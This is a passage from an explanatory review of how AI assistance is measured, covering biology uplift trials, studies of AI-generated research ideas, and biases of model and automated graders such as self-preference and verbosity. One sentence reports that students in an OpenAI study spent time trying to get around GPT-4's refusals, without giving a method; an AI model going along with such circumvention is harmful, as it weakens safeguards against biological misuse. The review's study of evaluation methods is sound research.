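Polish is another possible explanation. If the model drafts most of every document, all the documents will share its vocabulary, structure and thoroughness, whoever directed the work. Graders then lose the clues they normally use to recognise an expert and have to look for differences in the technical choices. Some differences did remain, as when the September specialists noticed a trade-off between parts of their design that the model had not flagged.

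Both explanations may be partly true. To separate them, Anthropic would need specialists and generalists to write the same kind of plan without AI. If graders could easily tell the two groups' plans apart, that would show that expertise is normally visible in such a document, though their failure to do so with AI-assisted plans would still be ambiguous. If they couldn't, Anthropic could learn little about AI from the exercise.

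The June graders also estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, far longer than 16 hours. But a grader who has only the document must judge the work partly by its length, and a language model can easily produce a long document.

In other parts of the system cards, experts tested the model and rated the results themselves. For Mythos 5.1, they scored both the model's help and the feasibility of the scenarios they had developed with it. Two of the three chemistry experts rated the help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it 0 out of 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Unlike blinded graders, people who rate their own work with a tool know what it contributed, but they also have a stake in the result.

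Expert graders also have gaps in their knowledge. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview independently concluded that it helps most in areas where the user knows least. Anthropic reports that one of them warned this impression may come partly from failing to recognise errors outside one's own field. A panel grading a plan that spans several disciplines would face the same problem.

### Outcomes that prose cannot improve

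Two studies from 2026 avoid the problem by measuring results that good writing can't change. Both tested novices and used language models from around mid-2025.

The first study took place in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together modelled a demanding laboratory workflow, without human guidance. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading language models.

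Participants handed in physical samples labelled with an ID code. Staff who did not know which group each sample came from intermixed the two groups' samples, then tested them with laboratory instruments against fixed numerical thresholds. This is close to effective blinding, since a liquid sample reveals nothing about a participant's writing style. Two coordinators who collected the samples knew the groups but took no part in the assessment.

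Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, the main outcome, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with a success rate for the language model group anywhere from a quarter of the control group's to 2.6 times it. Experts and skilled forecasters surveyed for a companion study had expected 27% and 12%.

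Other results lean towards a modest benefit. The language model group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing the results, they fitted a statistical model to all the tasks combined and estimated that the group's success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times the control group's, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

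One task came close to separating a plan's appearance from its content. Participants had to request materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. Those with language models submitted their first requests sooner, but their requests were correct about as often as the control group's. A study that scored requests on speed or thoroughness might have recorded a gain that made no difference in the lab.

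Zhang and colleagues' study took place entirely on computers. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions, most of which had a fixed answer. Language models increased accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The researchers report this as 4.16 times the control group's accuracy (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%. Accuracy itself rose to about three and a half times the control group's, which is still a large effect.

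Responses from people with language models were also about 38 words longer, contained more step-by-step lists, and were slightly less clear. These differences can't earn points on questions that ask for all the correct statements in a list, so a grader's preference for a style of writing can't explain the gain on those questions. The only set without a gain was the long-form problems, where the language model group scored 0.53 and the control group 0.58. Zhang and colleagues had accidentally left out part of the instructions, and they suspect that AI had less to add there because all participants had received the key scientific paper.

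The gap between the high scores for AI-assisted plans and the 5.2% in the laboratory is not good evidence of grader bias, because the results of the two studies above differ almost as sharply and neither study depended on anyone's opinion of a text. The two studies measured different skills. Answering a question requires information and reasoning, which a language model can supply directly, while laboratory work also requires manual skill and the ability to notice when something looks wrong and recover from mistakes. Participants in both of Hong and colleagues' groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model.

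Even an unbiased panel would therefore find more uplift in plans than researchers measure in a laboratory trial. Anthropic similarly says that even a perfect score in its protocol trial would leave a large gap between writing a protocol and carrying it out. The participants also differed from those in the laboratory trial, since the protocol writers had PhDs and a newer model. Measuring the graders' bias would require an independent check on the same plans, which none of these studies has.

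### Which mistake costs more?

If graders overrate polished plans, a developer may restrict a model that adds little danger. Such restrictions hinder people with legitimate reasons to ask about biology. In OpenAI's study, students with the ordinary GPT-4 spent a noticeable amount of time trying to get around its refusals, even though OpenAI had vetted the students and assigned the questions.

Graders can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real gain as polish. Brent and McKelvey (2025) warn in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security. OpenAI also considers false negatives potentially much more harmful than false positives in this field, and notes that the usual statistical tests guard mainly against false positives. Its own result was not statistically significant by those tests.

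A simple rule shows how much the balance of costs matters. If restrictions prevent the harm when the danger is real, they are worth imposing when

> probability that the danger is real > cost of a needless restriction / (cost of a needless restriction + cost of a missed danger)

If missing a real danger would be four times as bad as restricting a model needlessly, restriction is justified when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 20%. If it would be 50 times as bad, the threshold is about 2%. Suppose a trial leaves a developer 40% sure that a model is dangerous, and a closer look at the grading reduces this to 15%. That would reverse the decision to restrict the model in the first case but not in the second. When the possible harm is extreme, doubts about the graders have to be very strong to justify removing a safeguard.

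Biased scores can still do harm. With a threshold of 2%, almost any result would justify restrictions, so the trial would no longer help anyone decide which models need them most. A developer also has to choose how strict the measures should be, which depends on the size of the gain.

Writing style can also lower scores. In an automated test of long written answers, Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one task, just under Anthropic's benchmark of 0.80 for a notable capability. The earlier Mythos Preview had scored 0.81. Anthropic explains that the new model's answers were typically shorter than those of Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.82, and often skipped small steps that the rubric rewards. Anthropic did not treat the lower score as evidence that the model had become less capable, and it kept the safeguards.

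## Research ideas rated before and after they were carried out

In two linked studies led by Chenglei Si at Stanford University, experts rated computer science research proposals written by people and by a language model. Other researchers then carried out 43 of the proposals, and a new panel rated the results.

### Ideas from experts and from a model

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle human language, for the first study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* Each researcher had ten days to write one proposal, for $300 and a chance at a $1,000 bonus, and spent an average of 5.5 hours on it. Every proposal had to describe a new way of prompting a language model, for instance to make it less biased or better at mathematics. Such projects need little computing power, so other people could carry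 them out later.

For each of these ideas, a system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied one on the same topic. The system looked up related papers and drafted 4,000 short ideas per topic. Only about 200 of these were not near-duplicates. It then expanded these into full proposals and ranked them by comparing them in pairs. The top-ranked proposals formed one AI group of 49. Si chose 49 by hand for a second AI group, and 17 proposals were in both groups.

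*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI system in the study sampled many ideas, while each person contributed only one. The study therefore compared two ways of producing and selecting ideas. Most people thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on, which is close to their median.

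### One style for every proposal

Si and colleagues tried to equalise presentation in two steps. First, people and the model received the same sample proposal and filled in the same template, which covered the title, problem statement, motivation, method, step-by-step experiment plan, worked examples and fallback plan. The template made the proposals similar in layout and in the kinds of detail they included.

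Second, a language model rewrote all the proposals in one style. It could change wording, punctuation and layout, but had to keep every example, dataset and method name. In the formula for the measured gain, this should bring the differences in polish and in suspicion close to zero, because the human proposals become as fluent as a model's and a reviewer who recognises AI prose will see it in all of them. The method is also cheap, and it doesn't change how anyone does the task because the rewriting happens after the work is finished.

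Rewriting can change an idea's substance. Making a vague step clear can add thinking that the author hadn't done, and dropping a qualification can damage the idea. Si therefore checked that each human proposal had kept its content. The check was sensible but not blind, and Si had expected the AI ideas to do better (the other two researchers expected no difference). The instructions also included one deliberate change of content, updating any mention of the Claude or LLaMA models to the latest version.

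To test the blinding, the researchers asked experts to tell the rewritten human and AI proposals apart. The experts were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. But the researchers call this test small-scale and do not give the number of judgements. With 20 judgements, for example, that result would be compatible with a true accuracy from 27% to 73%.

Some differences also survived the rewriting. The AI proposals averaged 1,186 words, compared with 902 for the human ones. The AI proposals still had grand names for their methods, such as "Empathetic Cascading Networks" and "Adaptive Semantic Masking", while one of the human proposals was titled "Abstaining With Multilingual Knowledge". Such grand names could make an idea seem original before the reader reaches the method.

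### The first ratings

Seventy-nine experts wrote 298 reviews without knowing who or what had produced each idea. They used scales from 1 to 10. The table averages the scores for each idea first.

| Score | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by the model | AI ideas, chosen by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 5.45 |
| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
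| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |

The AI ideas' lead in novelty was statistically significant in every analysis. For the AI ideas ranked by the model, the lead was 0.76 points, or nearly 0.6 SD. The human ideas' small lead in feasibility was not significant. The AI ideas ranked by the model had about the same overall score as the human ideas. Those chosen by Si scored 0.63 points higher than the human ideas, which was significant when each review counted separately (*p* = 0.04) but not when each idea counted once (*p* = 0.06).

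Feasibility scores barely correlated with overall scores (0.10), compared with 0.73 for novelty and 0.85 for excitement, so an idea could do well by sounding new even if it would be hard to carry out. The reviewers also agreed little about which ideas were good. When half of the reviewers sorted ideas into the top and bottom quarter, the other half's scores matched 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement on the same measure was 72% for papers submitted to a major AI conference, where reviewers can see results.

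### Carrying out 43 of the ideas

For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then asked other researchers to carry out the ideas. Participants chose their preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without learning whether it came from a human or an AI. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. They could adjust details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Of the 66 who started, 43 finished, after an average of 103 hours of work. Nineteen of them had human ideas and 24 had AI ideas.

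Another 58 experts wrote 181 blind reviews of the papers and code. The table compares their scores with the scores the same ideas received as proposals.

| Score | Human, before | Human, after | Change | AI, before | AI, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
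| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas fell significantly more than the human ideas on all four scores. They also finished lower on all four, but none of these final differences was significant when each idea counted once. Three were significant when each review counted separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent. The study therefore gives good evidence that the AI ideas lost their early lead, but much weaker evidence that they turned out worse.

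The meaning of the scores changed between the rounds. An effectiveness score of 5 meant in the first round that an idea had some chance of a marginal improvement, and in the second that the experiments had produced mixed results. If the second scale was harsher, scores should have fallen in both groups. Subtracting one group's fall from the other's removes any shared shift and leaves a difference of 1.83 points for effectiveness.

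### Why did the AI ideas fall further?

Part of the difference may be *regression toward the mean*, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. Random assignment should prevent this on average, because nobody picked ideas for their scores. In this sample, however, the AI ideas that people carried out had scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the first study, and the human ideas had scored 4.83, compared with 5.10.

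If those gaps were due only to luck, 5.5 and 5.1 are fairer starting points. Measured from there, the AI ideas fell by about 1.4 points and the human ideas by 0.3, a difference of 1.1 instead of 1.8. By this rough calculation, luck in which ideas were drawn could explain about 40% of the result for effectiveness. It explains almost none of the result for novelty, where both groups started close to their averages in the first study.

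Changes during the work explain less. Participants made an average of 2.9 changes per human idea and 3.1 per AI idea, such as using a different dataset or a newer model. The one clear difference was that they dropped a planned evaluation by people from six AI ideas and no human ones. In one of the six, native speakers and cultural experts were to judge a model's answers. An early reviewer called that a possible major contribution. The participant used a model grader instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human judgement.

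Without these six ideas, the AI group's effectiveness score fell by 1.92 points, slightly more than with them included. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) also rules out the participants' changes as the cause of the gap and attributes it to the ideas and the judges.

Those six ideas were not very feasible, and the reviewers of the proposals had barely weighed feasibility in their overall scores. But participants rarely failed outright to carry out an idea. Only one dropped out because an idea was too vague, and the others who dropped out gave personal reasons.

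Effort is harder to rule out as a reason for the AI projects' lower scores. People working on AI ideas spent 94 hours on average, compared with 113 for those working on human ideas. Reviewers rated the two groups' code equally good and their papers equally faithful to the proposals, but scored the AI projects lower for soundness (4.73 against 5.38). Less effort could have produced weaker experiments, or the AI proposals may have contained weaker plans and people may have stopped sooner when a method clearly wasn't working.

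### Polish and plausible content

The second panel read papers by the people who had carried out the ideas, so it saw the results but not the wording of the proposals. The fall in scores would reflect both the loss of any appeal that wording still had after the rewriting and the discovery that some promising methods did not work.

Unlike polish, plausible content is part of what a proposal claims, such as a mechanism that sounds as if it would work or a dataset that seems to suit the question. Readers can misjudge it even when the writing is plain. One AI proposal planned to use a collection of ethical dilemmas that turned out not to exist. Another, Empathetic Cascading Networks, worked but did not do much better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

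Rewriting cannot remove this problem, because a model that follows its instructions will keep the attractive mechanism and the imaginary dataset. Reviewers of a proposal also have to assume things they can't check. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper." In the BCG business case, an answer key could show whether a coherent recommendation was also correct, but checking a research idea meant carrying it out, which took about 100 hours of work per idea.

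Since experts could not tell the rewritten proposals apart, untested content probably accounts for more of the fall than surface polish does. This doesn't easily explain the fall in novelty, though, because a failed experiment doesn't make a method less original. The later reviewers could count papers published up to December 2024 as earlier work, five months more than the first panel, but this applied to the human ideas too. Disappointing results may have lowered the novelty scores through a reverse halo effect. Ideas that lost more points for effectiveness also tended to lose more for novelty (correlation 0.43). The first panel may also have given too much credit to ideas that merely sounded new.

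In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to search for copying in 50 AI-generated research documents, most of them from a smaller version of Si and colleagues' system. The experts found that 12 documents (24%) closely matched or borrowed heavily from earlier work without credit, and the earlier work's authors confirmed this. The 12 included two of the four AI proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples.

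A rewritten copy still sounds original to a reviewer who doesn't know the source. But the experts did not examine human proposals in the same way, and researchers also borrow, so the 24% is not evidence that AI ideas are less original than researchers' ideas. Four published examples are too few to estimate how many of the proposals in Si's first study had this problem.

### Can readers predict which ideas will work?

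Si and colleagues found little sign that the ideas rated higher at first within each group did better later. Early and late overall scores correlated at −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones, and excitement scores for AI ideas correlated at −0.32. If the first ratings had measured the ideas' real promise, the higher-rated ideas should have done better once they were carried out.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) concludes from the study that novelty ratings only weakly predict whether an idea holds up. That may be right, but with 24 AI ideas, a measured correlation near zero is compatible with a true value anywhere from about -0.4 to 0.4. The early scores were also noisy, which would weaken the correlation even if reviewers had some ability to tell which ideas would hold up.

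*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether experts could predict which of two methods had performed better in a published comparison. Five experts read summaries of both methods without the results. Their majority vote was right for 48.9% of 45 difficult pairs, about the same as guessing. A model had written the summaries in a standard format, so differences in the original papers' prose can't explain the errors. In a further test, the experts often favoured mathematically complex ideas that had performed worse.

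Individual experts agreed with their panel's majority 75% of the time, which is only slightly more than chance. Each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people tossing coins would agree with it about 69% of the time. The experts could not tell which method would win, and mostly did not share a mistaken view.

Wen and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on the results of earlier papers. It got 64.4% of the same pairs right, and 63.6% of 33 comparisons between an idea from Si's project and an existing method. With so few comparisons, the second figure could be due to guessing.

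Experts may be better at predicting whether somebody can run an experiment than whether its method will outperform the alternatives. *HARPA* (Vasu, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) compared proposals from its own AI system with proposals from Si's. Experts rated HARPA's proposals 0.78 points higher for feasibility on a 10-point scale, and an automated research agent successfully ran 20 of 40, compared with 11 of 40 from Si's system. A run counted as successful if the agent carried out the experiment faithfully, even if the idea proved wrong. HARPA's system had received a description of the agent's abilities, so its proposals were partly tailored to the test.

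### Studies from 2026

Work from 2026 repeats only parts of Si's comparison. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) has a similar design. Ten people with postgraduate degrees rated descriptions of ideas from four sources, ten ideas per source. An automated system then tried to turn the same ideas into short research notes, which a model grader compared blind. This tests whether an idea can be developed further, but the final judgement still depends on a grader reading a text, so polish could affect it a second time.

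AI ideas also don't always get higher ratings than human ideas before they are carried out. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), a human panel preferred the human-written proposal for five of eight projects. In *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026), AI-generated economics research trailed human work by 2.23 SD on idea quality and 0.90 SD on execution. AI's early lead in Si's first study may therefore be specific to prompting research, where an unusual combination of steps can easily look like a new method.

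*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a newer project from Si's group, uses experimental results instead of ratings. Language models proposed ways to improve the training of other models, and an automated system ran the experiments and returned the results. The best idea developed with this feedback raised a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems to 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for the standard method and 68.8% for the best solution by students in a Stanford course.

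On a second task, training a small language model as fast as possible, the best AI idea cut the time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the human record was 2.1 minutes. An idea's wording and apparent promise could not affect these results, but the method works only where a single number measures what the researchers want. The models were also newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which generated the ideas in the first two studies. Those ideas are no longer a good guide to what AI can propose.

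## Language models and scoring engines as graders

Researchers often have a program score texts because human graders are slow and expensive, and few texts can be tested by experiment like the ideas in Si's newer project. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid $11.67 to have ChatGPT grade more than 4,000 image captions. Three graduate students graded the same captions for $6,480, taking an average of 54 hours each.

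### How a model grader works

A researcher sends a language model a prompt containing the text, the writer's task and the criteria, and asks for a verdict in a fixed format. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) distinguishes three formats. In direct assessment, the model gives one text a score, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two texts. In rubric-based evaluation, it decides whether the text meets each of several yes-or-no criteria, and ordinary software adds up the points.

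Asking for several scores at once can produce a halo effect in language models, as it does in people. Almog and colleagues found that when ChatGPT graded captions on three criteria in one prompt, it sometimes gave all three the same grade and justification, so they switched to a separate prompt for each criterion. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) reports the same problem and solution with 11 criteria for short stories.

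Zheng, Chiang and colleagues gave an early description of the main biases of model graders in their 2023 paper introducing MT-Bench, a set of conversations for comparing chatbots. *Position bias* is a tendency to favour a text because of where it appears, such as first of two. *Verbosity bias* is a preference for longer texts even when the extra words add nothing. *Self-preference* is a model grader's tendency to score its own text, or text like it, higher than other evidence of quality supports.

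The MT-Bench paper suggests a simple remedy for position bias, which is to run each comparison twice with the order swapped and count a win only if the model picks the same text both times. The other two biases are more serious for experiments on AI assistance. Verbosity bias is part of the weight on polish in the formula for the measured gain. Self-preference adds points to the AI group's texts, so it works like the penalty for suspected AI with its sign reversed.

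### An essay engine that counts features

Automated grading is older than chatbots. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) uses an engine called e-rater alongside human raters to score essays in the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. The engine combines measured features of the language into a score, and its developers calibrated it on essays written by people. Four of the features count errors in grammar, usage, mechanics and style. Others measure word complexity by the average length of the words, organisation by the logarithm of the number of discourse units (the parts of an essay, such as its introduction or a main point), and development by the logarithm of the average length of those units.

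The last two features have a side effect:

> log(number of units) + log(average length of a unit) = log(total length)

The essays that GPT-4o wrote for an ETS study had about 12 units of 44 words each, or roughly 520 words. An engine that rewards both the number of units and their length also rewards longer essays, regardless of their content.

For that study, *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) had ten language models each write 200 essays across two GRE topics, with a target of about 500 words per essay. Professional GRE raters scored all 2,000 essays from 0 to 6 without knowing that AI had written them. The table compares five of the models.

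| Model | Human raters | e-rater | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.42 | 5.00 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| Llama 1 13B | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

E-rater scored every model's essays higher than human raters did, by about 0.6 points on average excluding the first Llama. That model, from early 2023, is the clearest example. Human raters gave 78% of its essays a 2 or lower, while e-rater gave 78% of them a 4 or higher. The engine also understated differences in quality. Its averages for the best and worst models were only 1.3 points apart, compared with 3.0 for the human raters.

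Zhong and colleagues explain that the AI essays had almost flawless language but shallow content. In *AI-assisted Writing*, Hao (2026), who directs research at ETS, argues that the engine isn't flawed. The features it measures, like the clean prose Rezaei and Lovorn discuss, were a fair proxy for good reasoning until writers could get help from AI. But a human rater can notice that the proxy has failed, while e-rater applies the same weights to every essay.

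AI wrote these essays from start to finish, so the study doesn't measure how much e-rater would overrate a student's draft that a chatbot had polished. Such a draft would have fewer errors, which would improve four of the features.

### Stories, feedback and summaries

A language model can respond to a text's content, which e-rater can't, but its scores may still differ from people's. Tutone and colleagues collected 100 short stories that people had posted on Reddit and had five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 20 each. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and 115 human readers rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities. Neither Llama nor the readers were told who had written each story.

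| Quality | Readers: human stories | Readers: AI stories | Llama: human stories | Llama: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

Readers rated the two sets of stories similarly, with significant differences only in elaboration and authenticity, both favouring AI. Llama rated the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities and gave every AI story a perfect 5 on six of them.

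The perfect scores are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because Llama favored the AI stories on creativity about as much as the readers did (0.10 points, compared with 0.11). Only Llama's lead was statistically significant, because its scores hardly varied. The two disagreed more about fluency, where Llama put the AI stories 0.57 points ahead and the readers put them 0.19 ahead, and about originality (0.32 and 0.05). Llama may also favor the AI stories more than its scores show, since it couldn't score them above 5.

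The readers may not have seen the same texts as Llama, either. Of the 115 readers, 105 were native Italian speakers, who had the option of reading the stories in Italian. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who chose Italian was comparing AI stories with AI translations of human ones. Translation could have reduced the differences in style and made the readers look more impartial than they would have with the originals.

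*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) had a model grade its own feedback alongside feedback written by people. OpenAI's o1 wrote a feedback message for each of 90 answers from an introductory programming course, where students had explained a piece of code in plain English. Nine teaching assistants wrote 30 messages each, so every answer also got feedback from three of them. Three of the researchers scored all 360 messages blind, awarding up to two points for each of five criteria, such as pointing out an error or not giving away the solution. The model then scored the messages with the same rubric.

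The researchers gave o1's messages an average of 8.50 out of 10, higher than the assistants' mean of 7.9, though individual assistants' averages ranged from 5.97 to 9.63. However, o1 scored its own messages higher than the researchers did and the assistants' messages lower. If o1 had been the only grader, the researchers would still have concluded correctly that its feedback was better than a typical assistant's, but they would have overestimated the difference.

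Some of o1's grading errors were unrelated to its own text. For example, it rated the best assistant about equal to one of the weaker ones, which Chen and colleagues scored 2.6 points lower. The researchers had calibrated their scoring over three rounds of 20 messages, while o1 had only the written rubric, which may be one reason they agreed better with each other than with o1.

Other graders preferred machine text they had not written. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, had nine small language models compare human and machine summaries of articles. To limit verbosity bias, they used only human summaries of 95 to 105 words and asked the summarising models for about 100 words. Across 94,000 judgments, with both orders of presentation tested, the graders rarely chose the human summary. In eight of the nine models, the preference for machine text grew as the two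 summaries shared fewer words and phrases. The preference extended to summaries by a model that is tiny by current standards, with only 1 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training).

Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a grader has little basis for choosing between two nearly identical summaries. In those cases, the models tended to choose by position. As the summaries became more different, the models' choices could have shifted in either direction, but they shifted towards the machine-written summaries. The experiment can't show whether this was a mistake, because no people graded the summaries and some of the machine-written ones were probably better.

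### How the choice of grader can reverse a result

The graders in those studies disagreed mainly about the size of a difference, but in the caption experiment they disagreed about its direction. Almog and colleagues asked 208 online workers to describe 20 images each in 150 to 400 characters. They told a random half of the workers that a person would grade the captions, and the other half that ChatGPT would. A caption in the top 30% for its image earned a $1 bonus. ChatGPT and the graduate students then graded every caption on a scale from 0 to 9.

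ChatGPT gave an average of 6.32 points to captions by people who expected a human grader and 6.05 to captions by people who expected an AI grader. The graduate students scored the group that expected an AI grader higher, by 5.07 to 4.97. An experimenter who used only ChatGPT as a grader would have reported that expecting an AI grader made the work worse, while one who used only the students would have reported that it made the work better.

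Length explains the reversal. People who expected ChatGPT to read their captions wrote 251 characters on average, compared with 229 in the other group. An extra 100 characters added about 1 point to the graduate students' ratings but only 0.5 to ChatGPT's, so the 22 extra characters added about 0.22 points with the students and 0.11 with ChatGPT. Without the added length, the group that expected ChatGPT would be behind by roughly 0.12 points in the students' ratings and 0.38 in ChatGPT's. By both sets of ratings, then, people wrote slightly better captions of a given length when they expected a human to read them.

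This result is surprising because verbosity bias is supposed to be a weakness of model graders, but the human graders showed more of it. Their preference for longer captions may have been justified, since a longer caption can describe more of the picture. The graduate students also gave higher grades to captions with pasted text, some of which probably came from chatbots. Captions with pasted text were about twice as common among the people who expected ChatGPT.

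The reversal is less certain than its published *p*-values of 0.0001 and 0.0046 suggest. Those tests appear to treat every caption as independent, although each worker wrote 20. The students' difference of 0.10 points is small, and one of the three students did not show it.

### Recognition or familiarity?

One of the two main explanations for self-preference is that a model recognises its own text and favours it for that reason. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that the better a model could identify its own news summaries, the more it favoured them. Pombal and colleagues also found a link between recognition and preference when models graded with rubrics. These correlations don't prove that recognition causes the preference, because a model with a distinctive style might both recognise its text easily and favour that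 style.

The other explanation is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each next word (strictly, to each *token*, a word or part of a word), and *perplexity* measures how unpredictable it finds a whole text:

> perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token)

A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty. A perplexity of 20 means its predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens each time. Wataoka and colleagues argued in 2024 that graders favour text with low perplexity whoever wrote it, and that a model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. A model's text also tends to have low perplexity for other models with similar training.

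The story study fits this explanation, though in an odd way, because Llama tended to rate more predictable stories as more original. Perplexity correlated negatively with Llama's scores on all 11 qualities, and more strongly for novelty and originality than for surprise. Human readers also rated high-perplexity stories slightly lower, so they and Llama may share some preference for familiar prose. In contrast, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was more closely related to self-recognition and output length than to perplexity.

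Familiarity can explain why the small graders preferred summaries by other models, and why Llama preferred stories by five models from other companies, but recognition can't easily do so. Familiarity would also be harder for a study of AI assistance to work around. Researchers could avoid a grader's bias toward its own text by having participants use another company's model, but any model grader may give the AI group extra points if graders favour predictable prose in general.

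In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared list. The picks had no writing style, though their pattern could still identify the model that made them. When the graders did not know who had made the picks, self-preference disappeared, and after adjustments for quality and severity there was a small effect in the opposite direction. Labels naming the source brought bias back. The unlabeled result suggests that self-preference depends largely on polish, but choosing constraints is an unusual task, and graders may have had little else to base a preference on.

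### What if the model's own text is better?

A model may prefer its own text because that text is better. The researchers in the feedback study also preferred o1's messages to the average assistant's, so a good part of o1's preference was justified. For most writing, there is no way to determine how much of a model's preference is justified, but a program can check the answers to some tasks.

Pombal and colleagues used two collections of such tasks. One has 541 prompts with instructions like "no commas", and the other has 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests. They looked only at criteria that an answer had definitely failed, and counted how often each of 12 models wrongly passed it. They then compared the model's errors on its own answers with its errors on answers from unrelated models:

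> self-preference ratio = share of its own failures it passes / share of unrelated models' failures it passes

A model that passes 6% of its own failures and 4% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. Leniency alone doesn't produce a high ratio, because it raises both percentages. Writing better answers doesn't either, because the comparison uses only failures.

On the programming problems, eight of the 12 models had ratios clearly above 1, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.78 and GPT-5 at 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate grader, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It rarely passed anyone's failing code, and a ratio between two small shares can be very large. Still, most of GPT-5's high ratio remained after a control for difficulty, with ratios around 14 on the problems that graders found hardest. On the simpler instructions, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two significantly.

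So part of self-preference is undeserved, at least in code, but that part may have nothing to do with the answer being the model's own. A student who misunderstands a topic will mark their own wrong answer as right, and also a classmate's answer with the same mistake. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took questions on which a model had given the worse of two answers and measured how often it voted for that answer anyway. Then they replaced its answer with a similarly bad one from another model and measured again. They count only the difference between the two rates as self-preference.

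With this baseline, about half of the results reproduced from four earlier studies were no longer statistically significant. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests to chatbots, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own inferior answers 39.1% of the time, but this was only 6.8 percentage points more often than it voted for other models' inferior answers. The paper's introduction attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference to such uncertainty, though the abstract describes this figure differently.

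The remaining self-preference varied by model. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, the three smallest models showed no excess preference for their own answers on AlpacaEval. The excess was 4.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 9.2 for the 14-billion and 11.9 for the 32-billion. If that pattern held for other families, self-preference would be a bigger problem in capable graders than in weak ones. But AlpacaEval has no answer key, so three other models judged which answers were inferior, and their judgments may also have been biased.

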